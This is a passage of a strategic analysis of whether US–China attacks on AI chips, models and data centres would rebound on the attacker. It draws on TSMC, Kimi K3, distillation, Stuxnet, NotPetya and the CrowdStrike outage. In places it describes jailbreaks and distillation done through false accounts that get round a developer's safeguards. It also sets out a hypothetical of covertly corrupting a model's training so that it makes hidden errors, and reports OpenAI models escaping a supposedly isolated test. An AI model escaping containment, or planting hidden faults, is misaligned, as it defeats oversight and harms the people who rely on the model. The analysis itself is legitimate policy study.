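His argument is more persuasive for a limited attack, such as sabotage or a few missiles aimed at TSMC alone. Such an attack might not bring all the harm of a war, so the damage to China's own chip supply would be a larger share of the total harm to China. But China could hardly count on a missile strike staying limited, and covert sabotage would probably stop the factories for a shorter time.

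### Whether losing Taiwan would hurt the West more

*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that if China invaded Taiwan, Western AI would suffer far more than Chinese AI, and that the West's lead in chips could turn into a decisive Chinese advantage. It says that many analysts put the chance of an invasion in the next decade at 10 percent or more, and that China spends the equivalent of an American CHIPS Act on its chip industry each year. The 2022 act provided $52.7 billion.

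The claim about damage is probably right. The West would lose most of its new accelerators, while China would lose few, because export controls already keep it from getting most of the AI chips TSMC makes. The difference would be greater if the H200 trade and large rentals abroad ended.

The warning about a decisive advantage is much less certain, because the accelerators already in data centers would keep working. Suppose, with invented figures, that Western companies have 100 units of computing and add none after the war, while Chinese companies have 15 and SMIC adds 5 a year. If a fifth of all accelerators wear out or become obsolete each year, China overtakes the West in the seventh year. TSMC needs two to three years to build a factory, and by then Arizona, Samsung and Intel would probably be adding Western capacity again.

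SMIC might also not keep adding 5 units a year. It needs spare parts and servicing for its Western machines, and the United States, Japan and the Netherlands would presumably cut these off in a war. The loss of Taiwan would therefore also hurt China's AI industry through SMIC, though more slowly.

A Chinese government that fears losing an AI race cares how much an attack would hurt China relative to the United States, as well as how much it would hurt China itself. China could suffer a large loss and still gain ground on the United States, and its leaders would have to decide which mattered more.

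### Chinese parts in American data centers

American data centers depend on China for things other than chips. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* identifies several:

- **Transformers**, which reduce high-voltage electricity from the grid to a level that servers can use. China makes more than 70 percent of the special steel that goes into them. The United States has only two plants that can build the largest units.
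- **Optical modules**, which turn electrical signals into light so that servers can communicate through glass fiber. Chinese companies dominate part of the production.
- **Rare earths**, a group of metals used in the magnets of hard drives. China refines most of the world's supply.

The institute says the wait for a large transformer has grown from under a year to more than two years, or to more than four by another of its estimates. A victim that lost its transformers along with its servers might therefore wait longer for new transformers than for new chips.

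But a part can be essential to the buyer and worth very little to the seller. The institute estimates that a 100-megawatt data center needs 150 to 200 tons of transformer steel, so one the size of Amazon's 751-megawatt Indiana site would need about 1,100 to 1,500 tons. At an assumed $3,000 a ton, the steel would cost at most $4.5 million. Losing that sale would hardly affect a Chinese steelmaker. So the 70 percent share lets China put pressure on the United States but does almost nothing to restrain China from attacking.

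Optical modules and servers earn far more. The companies' 2024 accounts show the most that they could lose.

| Company | Product | Share of 2024 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Innolight | Optical modules | More than 80 percent from outside mainland China |
| Eoptolink | Optical modules | More than 70 percent from outside mainland China |
| Foxconn Industrial Internet | Servers and network equipment | About half from cloud computing equipment, worldwide |
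| Jinpan | Transformers | Under a third from outside mainland China |

These shares are upper limits, because the companies also sell outside the United States, and Foxconn Industrial Internet sells cloud equipment inside China. Innolight and Eoptolink are the most exposed, since large American cloud companies and Nvidia buy most of the world's fastest modules. Foxconn Industrial Internet is listed in Shanghai, but part of any loss would fall outside China, because its parent, Hon Hai, is Taiwanese and the group also assembles servers in Mexico and the United States.

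If China destroyed one American data center, these companies would probably lose nothing. Like Nvidia, they would already have been paid for their equipment, and the owner would need new modules and transformers. An attack that only halted a training run wouldn't change their orders. They would suffer if Washington responded by banning Chinese parts, but that harm would come from American punishment, not from the loss of the data center.

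They would lose far more if China destroyed TSMC. A data center that can't get accelerators doesn't need the optical modules that connect them, so Innolight's American orders would collapse within months. Innolight would also struggle to make modules for anyone else, because the fastest ones contain signal-processing chips from American designers such as Marvell and Broadcom, and TSMC makes many of those chips. Thompson's argument concentrates on the Chinese companies that buy chips and leaves out those that sell equipment to TSMC's customers. Those suppliers would lose billions of dollars a year, which would be disastrous for them but small beside the cost of a war.

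China could also withhold these parts instead of attacking anything. In October 2025 it announced strict licensing for exports of rare earths, including those used to make advanced chips, then suspended the new rules within weeks as part of a trade truce with the United States. An embargo could not stop a training run this month, as sabotage could, because existing data centers would keep running. But it could slow American data center construction over several years. It would be less dangerous than an attack and Beijing could reverse it, though Chinese exporters would lose sales.

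## Trace the models: who builds on the rival's AI

An American company can download a Chinese model, whereas transformers and optical modules have to be shipped across an ocean. In August, Chen (2026) reported in *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* that Harvey, a San Francisco company that makes AI software for lawyers, had built its first in-house model on Kimi K3, from the Beijing developer Moonshot AI. An American attack on Moonshot could therefore affect a product that American lawyers use. The extent of the harm would depend on how Harvey gets the model.

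### Calling, downloading and copying

A company can depend on a rival country's model in three ways:

- **Calling it over the network.** The company's software sends each question to the developer's servers and receives an answer. The company never holds the model itself.
- **Running downloaded weights.** The company copies an open-weight model's parameters and runs them on its own computers, as Harvey can with K3.
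- **Training on its outputs.** A developer collects the rival model's answers and trains its own model on them. This is called distillation.

The same attack has a different effect on each kind of user.

| Attack on the developer | Company that calls the model | Company that downloaded it | Company that trains on its outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupting its service | Loses the model at once | Loses nothing | Can't collect new answers but keeps the old ones |
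| Halting its next training run | Gets the next version late | Gets the next version late | Waits longer for a better model to learn from |
| Quietly corrupting its next model | Gets faulty answers until the developer fixes the fault | Has a faulty copy if it upgrades | May train the fault into its own model |

### Stock and flow

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and released the weights on July 27. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) called it the largest open model in the world at the time. An attack on Moonshot can interrupt the release of any better models it may develop later, but the copies of K3 that companies have already downloaded keep working on those companies' computers.

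Suppose, with invented figures, that two American companies each pay $100,000 a month to use the same Chinese model. One calls it over the network and the other runs a downloaded copy. An equally good American model would cost either company $300,000 a month. An attack then shuts the Chinese developer down for six months, just before it would have released a new model that cut each company's cost to $50,000 a month.

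- The company that calls the model has to switch to the American one. It pays $250,000 a month more than it would have paid without the attack, or $1.5 million in all, and its product may fail until it has switched.
- The company with the downloaded copy carries on at $100,000. It misses a saving of $50,000 a month, or $300,000 in all.

The second figure would be even smaller if another Chinese developer, such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, released a similar model in the meantime. It would be larger if the attack lasted longer, because a downloaded copy falls further behind newer models every month.

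Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing power, according to Krywko (2026) in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once the weights were public, other companies could run the model and take the customers Moonshot had turned away.

Few companies can run K3 themselves, though. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2,800 gigabytes. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 20 of them just to hold the model, which would cost about $500,000 at an assumed $25,000 each. Smaller companies can pay a hosting company to run the model and use it over the network. If the host's servers are in Virginia, an attack on Moonshot in Beijing doesn't interrupt their access.

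American users may soon get new Chinese models less often, even without an attack. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Moonshot might need a year or more between major releases, instead of six months, if it loses all its rented computing abroad. A person who knows the company's operations estimated that Kimi K4 could slip to about the middle of 2027. If American sabotage delayed K4 by six months, Harvey would suffer the same kind of loss as it would from the November 2026 rule on rented computing. Washington either accepted that loss or didn't consider it when it wrote the rule.

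### How many foreign companies use Chinese models

Nobody knows how much American business depends on Chinese models, because a company that downloads one doesn't have to tell anyone. Each available measure captures part of that dependence.

**Downloads.** Most developers publish open-weight models on the website of Hugging Face, an American company. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face reported in November 2025 that Chinese developers had about 17 percent of downloads of new models over the previous year, and American developers had just under 16 percent. But downloads are an imperfect measure of use. A download may be a student's experiment or an automated system fetching the same file again, while a hosting company can download a model once and serve it to a million people.

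**Traffic.** OpenRouter, an American company that passes developers' requests to many models, reported in December 2025 that Chinese open-weight models handled about 13 percent of its traffic over a year, and nearly 30 percent in some weeks. Its customers can easily change models and often look for a low price, so they probably use Chinese models more than large companies do. Its data also leaves out what companies run on their own machines or buy directly from OpenAI. Both figures predate K3.

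Harvey's product Tenet is good evidence that an American company relies on a Chinese model, but one example doesn't show how common this is. The article about it comes from Chinese state media, which has an interest in showing American demand for Chinese models, and Harvey itself is the source of the claim that Tenet performs very well on complex legal work.

When the White House considered restricting Chinese open-weight models in July, more than 20 companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, wrote to oppose it. In a separate letter, 200 smaller technology companies warned that restrictions would weaken American start-ups, according to The Week's *AI*. This opposition suggests that American companies need Chinese models, although Microsoft and Nvidia also sell the computing that open models run on.

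Companies in other countries use the models too. Shivam, in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, describes Indian businesses that use models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. If an American attack hurt those businesses, Washington would lose some goodwill in India, but that loss would not be blowback.

### How far behind the closed models they are

The gap in quality between Chinese open models and American closed ones affects how much an American company would lose by switching from a Chinese model to an American one. If the American model is at least as good, the company loses only the difference in price.

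K3 came close to the best American models in July. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several tests, including programming, but trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest models on the market, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. It also cost several times less to use. Analysts quoted in Shen (2026), *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, thought it could narrow the American lead to weeks.

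The gap was much wider in hacking tests. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarizes a joint British and American government evaluation from July. In one test, models had to turn 41 recent software flaws into working attacks. K3 never reached the most severe result, while the best closed models reached it on about 20 of the 41 on average. In a 32-step exercise on a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the exercise in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models in six or seven. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get those results. The evaluation covered only hacking, and a model that is weak at hacking can still be good at other work, such as drafting contracts.

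American developers have released better models since July. If K4 arrives in mid-2027, the gap may well widen, and fewer American companies would then suffer from an attack on Moonshot.

### Governments and labs limit who uses what

Chinese companies have much less access to American models than American companies have to Chinese ones. Anthropic doesn't allow anyone in China to use its models. China requires public chatbots to register with its internet regulator, which is not known to have approved any leading American model. A Chinese attack that took Claude offline would therefore disrupt few Chinese businesses, not counting any that use it covertly.

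The United States has mainly restricted purchases by its own government. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes these bans but finds that, by mid-October, the Commerce Department had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, for distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in the summer that such listings and sanctions were "on the table" (Thorbecke, *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for 'Open' AI*). Because of the purchase bans, federal agencies would lose little from an attack on Moonshot, but private companies such as Harvey are still exposed.

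A complete ban could hurt American companies more than an attack would, because an American law could force Harvey to stop using K3, while sabotage in Beijing can't remove it from Harvey's computers. After such a law, sabotage would hurt the United States less, since no American company would still depend on the target.

**China's draft export rules.** Beijing may also limit the flow of new weights. In October 2026 it proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports, and it began requiring companies to register such exports immediately. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporting the core technology of a large model, including its weights, would require a license if the model met any one of three tests:

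- Its training used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. No Chinese model had reached that by October 20, and the largest had used about a fifth as many.
- It has at least two trillion parameters. K3 and three other Chinese models exceed this.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use.

The draft exempts technology that is already public, so it wouldn't affect open models that have already been released. It also wouldn't restrict foreign customers who call a Chinese model over the network, according to Reuters reporting that Shivam cites. It is unclear how the rules would affect future open releases such as K4. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson promised automatic licenses for open-source development, which would allow exports once the developer had registered, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The Chinese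 law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that companies can't rely on such concessions until the final rules appear.

If Beijing held back new weights, American companies that wanted the latest Chinese models would have to use them on servers run by Chinese companies. An attack on those servers would immediately stop the American companies' software. So a Chinese rule that reduced American access could make the remaining American users more vulnerable to an American attack.

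### The June 2026 directive

Companies that call a model over the network can lose access to it by government order, as happened with two American models in June 2026. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models, for all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including its own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. Its other models stayed available.

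Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. It replied that the technique had found only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. On June 26 Washington let some American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, 19 days after the order.

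American customers lost access along with foreign ones. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies to check which of their internal tools and customer services called the two models automatically. Some could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, which was still running. The shutdown reached Amazon's cloud platform as well as Anthropic's own app. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) called it commercially costly, but nobody has published a total for the losses.

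A Chinese attack with the same effect would have done little direct harm to Chinese companies, since Anthropic already excluded them, and might have helped some of them. Critics of the directive said it gave Chinese open-source developers time to catch up, and a customer who had lost Fable 5 could have tried a Chinese model.

Because Washington had cut off businesses and government users in allied countries without warning, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without leading AI developers of their own keep open-weight models as one of several safeguards. They warn, however, that many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and that Washington or Beijing could restrict new ones. A British company that followed the advice would already have its own copy of a model, so it would be better protected if either country attacked the other's developers.

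### Chinese developers that learn from American models

Chinese developers may depend on American models even though they can't use them openly. They may do so through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones. The dispute is about developers that collect a competitor's answers without permission, often through false accounts.

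Anthropic has made the most detailed accusations. In February 2026 it said that three Chinese developers, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, had used more than 24,000 false accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September it alleged nearly 200 million exchanges and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, another Beijing developer. The two totals cover different companies, so they don't measure growth. OpenAI has said that people associated with Moonshot took part in an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning.

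In July, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between several ways of reaching American models to avoid detection.

Moonshot denies that K3's performance came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture. China's Commerce Ministry said that the wider accusations had no factual or legal basis, and later accused Washington of "AI hegemonism", according to *What Chinese AI model Kimi's success says about the next phase* in The Indian Express. GZERO Media reported that several AI researchers also doubted that the accusation about K3 was technically plausible.

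The dates make it unlikely that Fable 5 contributed much to K3. Anthropic had offered Fable 5 for only a few days when the June directive took effect, and customers got it back about two weeks before Moonshot unveiled K3. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers to refine a nearly finished model, but not for most of its training. It had much longer to collect answers from older Claude models. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its replies. This suggests distillation but doesn't prove it, because a model could also pick up the name from text on the web that Claude wrote.

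Anthropic's strongest specific claim is that Moonshot passed its own users' questions to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов* reports that in one case Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests through 5,380 false accounts, most of them linked to Singapore and Japan. If this is accurate, part of Moonshot's chatbot was calling an American model remotely, and an attack on Anthropic could have interrupted it immediately. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, and outsiders can't inspect its account records, so the claim needs independent confirmation.

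American countermeasures give a rough idea of how much an attack would slow Chinese developers, because they cut off the same supply of answers from American models. A person familiar with Z.AI told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November. Another source said that safeguards had slowed Moonshot too. Both sources are anonymous. Z.AI also faces the new limits on rented computing, so it's hard to tell how much of its delay came from the safeguards.

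Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that distillation matters most in post-training, the later stage in which a developer refines a model's behavior. Losing it therefore delays the smaller updates between major releases. Pretraining, which builds the model's basic abilities, depends mainly on computing power. A Chinese attack on Anthropic would thus slow Chinese updates sooner than it slowed flagship models.

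Chinese developers also have substitutes. They keep the answers they have already collected, and Moonshot has reportedly begun to distill from Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to access. Only an attack on several American companies at once would cut off the supply of new answers. Halting one training run at Anthropic would leave its current models online and postpone a better one.

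This dependence gives Beijing some reason not to damage American developers, since China would lose a source of its own progress. But the United States is trying to end the dependence. Anthropic tightened its safeguards again in October 2026. If they work, Chinese developers will learn less from American models' answers, and an attack on those models will hurt China less. Ben Thompson makes a similar argument about TSMC, that China has less to lose from an attack on the company if it can't get its chips.

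### Corruption can come back through a download

A model outage harms users until they find another model, and users with their own copies may not notice. But if the model was corrupted before they downloaded it, their copies keep the fault, and the harm comes after the download.

Suppose an American operation tampered with Kimi K4's training so that the model made hidden errors in a certain kind of work. Moonshot wouldn't know and would publish the weights. Harvey might then build its next legal model on K4, and a hosting company might offer K4 to thousands of other American businesses. The more popular K4 became, the more harm the operation would do in the United States. Copies of K3 would be unaffected because the tampering came later, so only companies that upgraded would be at risk.

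Washington could warn American companies not to use K4, but a warning broad enough to work would probably reach Moonshot as well. If Washington kept quiet, it would let American companies build on a model it knew was faulty.

The risk depends on whether the developer releases the model. A corrupted model that the Chinese army kept to itself would not reach American companies, but a commercial developer may reuse the data or parts of an unreleased model in its next public model.

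China would face less of this risk by corrupting a closed American model than the United States would by corrupting a model that China gives away. Claude's weights, for example, stay with Anthropic and its cloud partners, and most of its legitimate users are in the United States and allied countries. The fault could still reach Chinese developers that had trained their models on Claude's answers.

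**Hugging Face.** American and Chinese developers both publish on Hugging Face, so both rivals depend on it. Taking the site offline would stop new downloads but leave existing copies running. Chinese developers would lose their main route to foreign users. Users inside China would notice less than Americans would, because China already blocks the site and many developers there use ModelScope, a similar service from Alibaba.

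Someone who altered a popular model's files on Hugging Face could harm people who then downloaded it, whatever their nationality. The site's production systems have already been breached once, in July 2026, when several OpenAI models got out of a test the company believed was isolated, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount.

Developers can help users detect altered files by publishing a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the contents. Users can compare it with the fingerprint of their own copy. But if someone corrupts the model before the developer publishes it, the fingerprint will match the corrupted file.

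## Check whether malicious code would spread to the attacker's own systems

Malicious code can reach companies that have never dealt with the victim, whereas a corrupted model harms only companies that use it or build on it. Code that an attacker writes for a single Chinese data center might also work in American ones, because they run much of the same software.

### Two ways that code can come back

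A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help, and it may keep spreading after it reaches its target. The attacker's own companies are at risk if they run the same software as the infected computers and are connected to them, even indirectly.

**Reuse.** Many attacks depend on a flaw in a program. If the victim finds the attacker's code, its engineers can study it, find the flaw and use it themselves. The attacker's companies are at risk if they run the same program and haven't fixed the flaw.

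A worm can spread worldwide in hours. Reuse of the flaw it exploits is slower, because somebody has to choose a new target. If the victim's government uses the flaw to hit back, the harm is retaliation and counts as P in the inequality B > P + N + E. If a criminal gang or a third country uses it, the harm is blowback and counts as E.

A government could protect its own companies by having them patch the program before the attack. But the makers of a widely used program normally release patches to all their customers, so the rival's companies could install the patch too, and the attack would no longer work.

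### Stuxnet spread widely and did little harm abroad

Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear program, is generally thought to be the joint work of the United States and Israel. *W32 Stuxnet Dossier*, a report from the security company Symantec (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), counted about 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010, about 60 percent of them in Iran and the rest in more than 150 other countries. The true number was probably higher, because the researchers could see only the computers that contacted the attackers' servers.

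Each copy of Stuxnet recorded the computers it had passed through, and researchers used these records to trace 12,000 infections back to five initial targets, all organizations with a presence in Iran. The worm apparently spread beyond them through their partners.

In Symantec's early count, about 1.6 percent of the computers infected with Stuxnet were in the United States, or about 1,600 out of 100,000. The oil company Chevron found the worm in its systems in 2010, but it apparently caused no damage there, according to Lawfare. Its makers had written it to alter one specific kind of industrial control system, so on other computers it did little except copy itself.

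IEEE Spectrum reported that Mark Koelmel, a Chevron manager, doubted the American government knew how far Stuxnet had spread and expected the downside to be far worse than what the operation had achieved. No published figure supports him, and the direct cost to American companies was probably small. The number of infections is a poor measure of harm to the attacker, since a worm can reach thousands of computers without stopping any of them.

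Falliere and colleagues think the attackers may have accepted the wider infections in order to reach computers with no internet connection. Attackers could face the same trade-off with AI. Cutting training machines off from the internet makes them harder to break into, but a determined attacker may then use code that is more likely to spread.

### NotPetya reached Russian companies

NotPetya did far more damage. On June 27, 2017, Russian military intelligence released it through Ukrainian accounting software that companies used to file taxes. It made the data on infected computers unreadable and demanded a ransom, but its makers had no way to restore the files. It spread to foreign companies through their Ukrainian offices. The Danish shipping company Maersk lost about $300 million and had to reinstall 45,000 PCs. The White House blamed the Russian military in February 2018, a few hours after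 the British government, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018).

NotPetya is another example of reuse, though an imperfect one. It spread partly through a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency may have been the first to exploit, according to CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked the agency's tool in April 2017, and Russia was using it within three months. American companies such as the drugmaker Merck therefore lost money partly because of a tool that their own government had probably made. But because the tool was leaked, the case doesn't show how often victims learn of a flaw by studying an attack.

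Microsoft had already released a Windows patch, but many companies hadn't installed it. NotPetya could also spread from an unpatched computer to a patched one on the same network. A flaw can therefore remain dangerous to companies in the attacker's own country long after their government could have warned them.

**Russia's own losses.** Evraz, a Russian metal producer, reported a cyberattack that day, according to Fortune (2017). The oil company Rosneft and the bank Sberbank were also victims. The Russian government later pointed to such infections to deny responsibility (Fortune, 2018).

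Tom Johansmeyer, writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, estimates that Russia bore perhaps $245 million of a worldwide loss of $10 billion. No Russian company's published accounts support the figure, so he built it up from Western ones:

1. Maersk and Merck lost between 0.65 and 1 percent of their annual revenue.
2. The same shares of Rosneft's and Sberbank's revenue come to between $880 million and $1.4 billion.
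3. Both companies kept operating, so he counts only a fifth of the lower figure, about $180 million.
4. He adds $65 million for about 18 other Russian victims, having doubled the number of known victims to allow for unreported ones.

Johansmeyer admits that the fifth is arbitrary. As a check, he tripled his result and found even the tripled figure implausibly high given Russia's total losses from cyberattacks that year. But the method leaves out losses at companies that weren't infected themselves but had an infected supplier, and for NotPetya those losses were much larger than the direct ones.

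### Losses passed to the victims' customers

Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, studied eight large companies that NotPetya had infected, including Maersk, Merck and FedEx. The eight reported losses of about $1.8 billion. The researchers compared each of 233 customers and 320 suppliers of these companies with similar companies that had no tie to a victim. In their example, two American makers of medical equipment are alike except that one ships with Maersk and the other with Evergreen Marine, which NotPetya did not infect. If the Maersk customer's profits fall more after June 2017, the attack is the likely reason.

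The customers lost about $7.3 billion in profit, four times as much as the victims. Their annual profit fell by an amount equal to 1.3 percent of their assets, or about a quarter of the typical company's profit. The loss was concentrated among customers with only one to four suppliers in the victim's industry. Those with five or more had no measurable loss. The researchers found no significant loss among the victims' suppliers or the customers' own customers. Crosignani and colleagues published the study in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2023, with the same fourfold estimate.

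The study excludes Russian and Ukrainian companies, but it gives a rough way to extend Johansmeyer's figure.

| Estimate of Russia's loss | Amount | Share of Russia's 2017 output |
|---|---|---|
| Johansmeyer's estimate | $245 million | 0.016 percent |
| Three times that, his check | $735 million | 0.047 percent |
| His estimate plus four times as much for customers | About $1.2 billion | 0.08 percent |

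The figure in the last row is probably too high, because most of the eight companies in the study had to stop work for weeks, while Rosneft kept its oil flowing and so had little disruption to pass on. Even so, insurance scholars cited by Johansmeyer would call a single event severe only if it cost at least 0.2 percent of national output.

Russia probably suffered little because few Russian companies had a reason to install Ukrainian tax software. According to figures from the Slovak security company ESET, published by UNIAN, Russia had 0.8 percent of the infections, while Germany had 9 percent and Ukraine 75 percent. Losses were distributed differently. By Johansmeyer's figures, Ukraine bore at most $560 million, under 6 percent of the total, because the largest losses fell on a few multinationals. The figures for individual companies are also uncertain. Crosignani and colleagues put Merck's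 loss at $670 million, while Johansmeyer counts about $1.7 billion from its insurance.

The study suggests looking at who buys from an attacked AI company and whether they could buy elsewhere. An American start-up that can switch between several models would be like the customers that lost nothing. A retailer that keeps all its records with one cloud company would be much more exposed. The finding on suppliers agrees with the earlier estimate that Nvidia would lose little if an attack disabled one of its customers.

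### The virus that stopped TSMC in 2018

A worm can also damage a factory that nobody targeted. On the evening of August 3, 2018, a virus spread through TSMC's plants in Hsinchu, Taichung and Tainan. It was a variant of the WannaCry worm, which had infected more than 200,000 users in over 150 countries the year before. Johansmeyer attributes WannaCry to North Korea. According to Carrier Management (2018), the virus got in with the software for a new machine, which a supplier had installed without scanning it for viruses. TSMC (2018) called this an accident.

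TSMC had about 80 percent of the affected machines working again within two days and the rest by August 6. It first expected to lose 3 percent of its revenue for the quarter, then lowered its estimate to 2 percent, or about $170 million based on the $8.49 billion it reported. It recovered about 75 percent of the affected shipments before the quarter ended.

At that time TSMC made chips for both Huawei and Nvidia (Cyjax, 2018). TSMC didn't say which customers had to wait, but the virus disrupted a supplier that both countries needed, so harm could spread through it to either country. The harm was small because the stoppage lasted only days. A virus that ruined machines, or that spoiled chips unnoticed, could have done far more damage.

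Huawei now gets its newer chips from SMIC, so a virus confined to TSMC would do less harm to Chinese AI. But the two foundries still buy machines from some of the same companies. If a virus came in with a toolmaker's software, as one did in 2018, it might reach factories in both countries.

### CrowdStrike: a common failure that mostly missed China

On July 19, 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed their Windows computers. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed procedures, and some emergency lines stopped working. Microsoft counted 8.5 million affected devices, fewer than 1 percent of all Windows machines, according to *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024).

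The CrowdStrike outage hardly affected China. Gao Feng of the research company Gartner said it had affected only some foreign companies there, because local companies basically don't use CrowdStrike. Chinese state media reported that international flights at Beijing's two airports ran normally. Most Chinese PCs do use Windows, which accounted for about 87 percent of PC shipments in mainland China in 2023, according to NBC Chicago's *Here's why China was largely unaffected by Friday's IT outage* (2024).

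The outage was close to a natural experiment, because American and Chinese offices both ran Windows but only the American ones commonly had CrowdStrike's program installed. The difference in damage is strong evidence that using separate software keeps a failure in one side's software from spreading to the other. However, the separation has to include the software that fails. If the fault had been in Windows itself, China could have suffered as badly as the United States, or worse.

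KrASIA's *China escapes largely unscathed amid CrowdStrike IT outage* links the separation to Beijing's policy of replacing foreign technology, including Microsoft's, though the policy had clearly not removed Windows from most computers. Rich Bishop, whose company publishes foreign software in China, gave a simpler reason, saying that many of the threats CrowdStrike guards against come from China and that Chinese companies buy security software from Tencent, 360 and other local suppliers.

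The CrowdStrike outage is limited evidence about attacks on AI. It was an accident, so it can't show whether a government would cause such a failure on purpose if it could. It affected office computers and the services that depended on them, while AI models mostly run on servers with a different operating system. The internet also kept working. *Measuring the Effects of the CrowdStrike Outage on Internet Traffic* (Raghavajosyula, 2025) examined five European networks and found a noticeable fall in total traffic, of about 8.5 percent, in only one.

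Nobody has measured the outage's indirect cost to Chinese companies, such as exporters whose American customers couldn't place orders. After NotPetya, customers of the infected companies lost more than the infected companies did, so Chinese companies probably lost some money even though their software was separate.

### What runs underneath American and Chinese models

Nvidia's CUDA and Huawei's CANN differ, but the layers of software around them are often the same.

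| Layer | Common choice on Nvidia chips | Common choice on Huawei's Ascend chips |
|---|---|---|
| Program that runs a finished model for users | vLLM | vLLM with an Ascend plugin |
| Framework for building and training models | PyTorch | PyTorch with an Ascend adapter |
| Chipmaker's software | CUDA | CANN |
| Operating system | Linux | Linux |

vLLM is a free program that many companies use for inference. The instructions for running it on Huawei's chips, vLLM's *Installation*, require Linux, PyTorch 2.10.0 and CANN 9.0.1. A description of the plugin by vLLM says that popular open-source models run on Ascend chips this way, and that the developers who maintain vLLM recommend it. So a Chinese data center can replace every Nvidia chip with a Huawei one and go on using much of the same software as a data center in Virginia. The instructions don't show how many Chinese operators do this.

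Operators that use the same program don't always have the same flaws. The plugin keeps the code for Huawei's chips separate from the rest of vLLM, so a flaw in the plugin would affect only Ascend users, while one in the shared code could affect both countries. Flaws also vary by version. An earlier release of the plugin needed PyTorch 2.9.0, and an operator that hasn't upgraded may have a flaw that others have fixed, or lack one that a later version introduced.

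CUDA is also a shared dependency for now, because many Chinese developers still train on Nvidia chips. If an American operation used a flaw in CUDA to disrupt a Chinese training run, the victim might discover a flaw that nearly every large American developer shares. Using a flaw in CANN would carry almost no such risk, because hardly any American company uses Huawei's accelerators. As Chinese developers move training to Ascend, more of the possible American attacks will exploit software that American companies rarely use.

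If China were the attacker, a flaw in CUDA would still be the natural way to reach many American developers at once, but the move would leave China with fewer Nvidia users of its own to worry about. A flaw in Linux or PyTorch would remain a risk to both countries.

### Which attacks separation contains

Here is how this applies to an American operation against a Chinese AI developer.

| What the operation depends on | Who else uses it | Risk that code or a flaw comes back |
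|---|---|---|
| A flaw in CANN | Almost nobody in the United States | Very small |
| A fault in a Chinese security product | Some foreign companies' offices in China | Mostly limited to those offices |
| A flaw in CUDA | Nearly all large American developers | Serious, however few Chinese developers still use it |
| A flaw in Linux, PyTorch or vLLM | Companies in both countries | Serious, whichever chips China uses |
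| A stolen password or a disloyal employee | Nobody | None |

Separate national stacks keep an attack from spreading to the attacker's own systems only if the two countries don't share the software the attack depends on. Huawei's progress in chips therefore lowers the risk of blowback from some attacks on Chinese AI, but not from a worm that spreads through Linux.

Separate AI software also wouldn't stop a worm from spreading through a multinational's ordinary office network, as NotPetya did. An American company with a branch in Shanghai may have to install Chinese software there, and code hidden in that software could reach the head office through the company's network. This risk depends on how companies arrange their networks. Amazon's and Microsoft's Chinese clouds, for example, run separately from their global ones.

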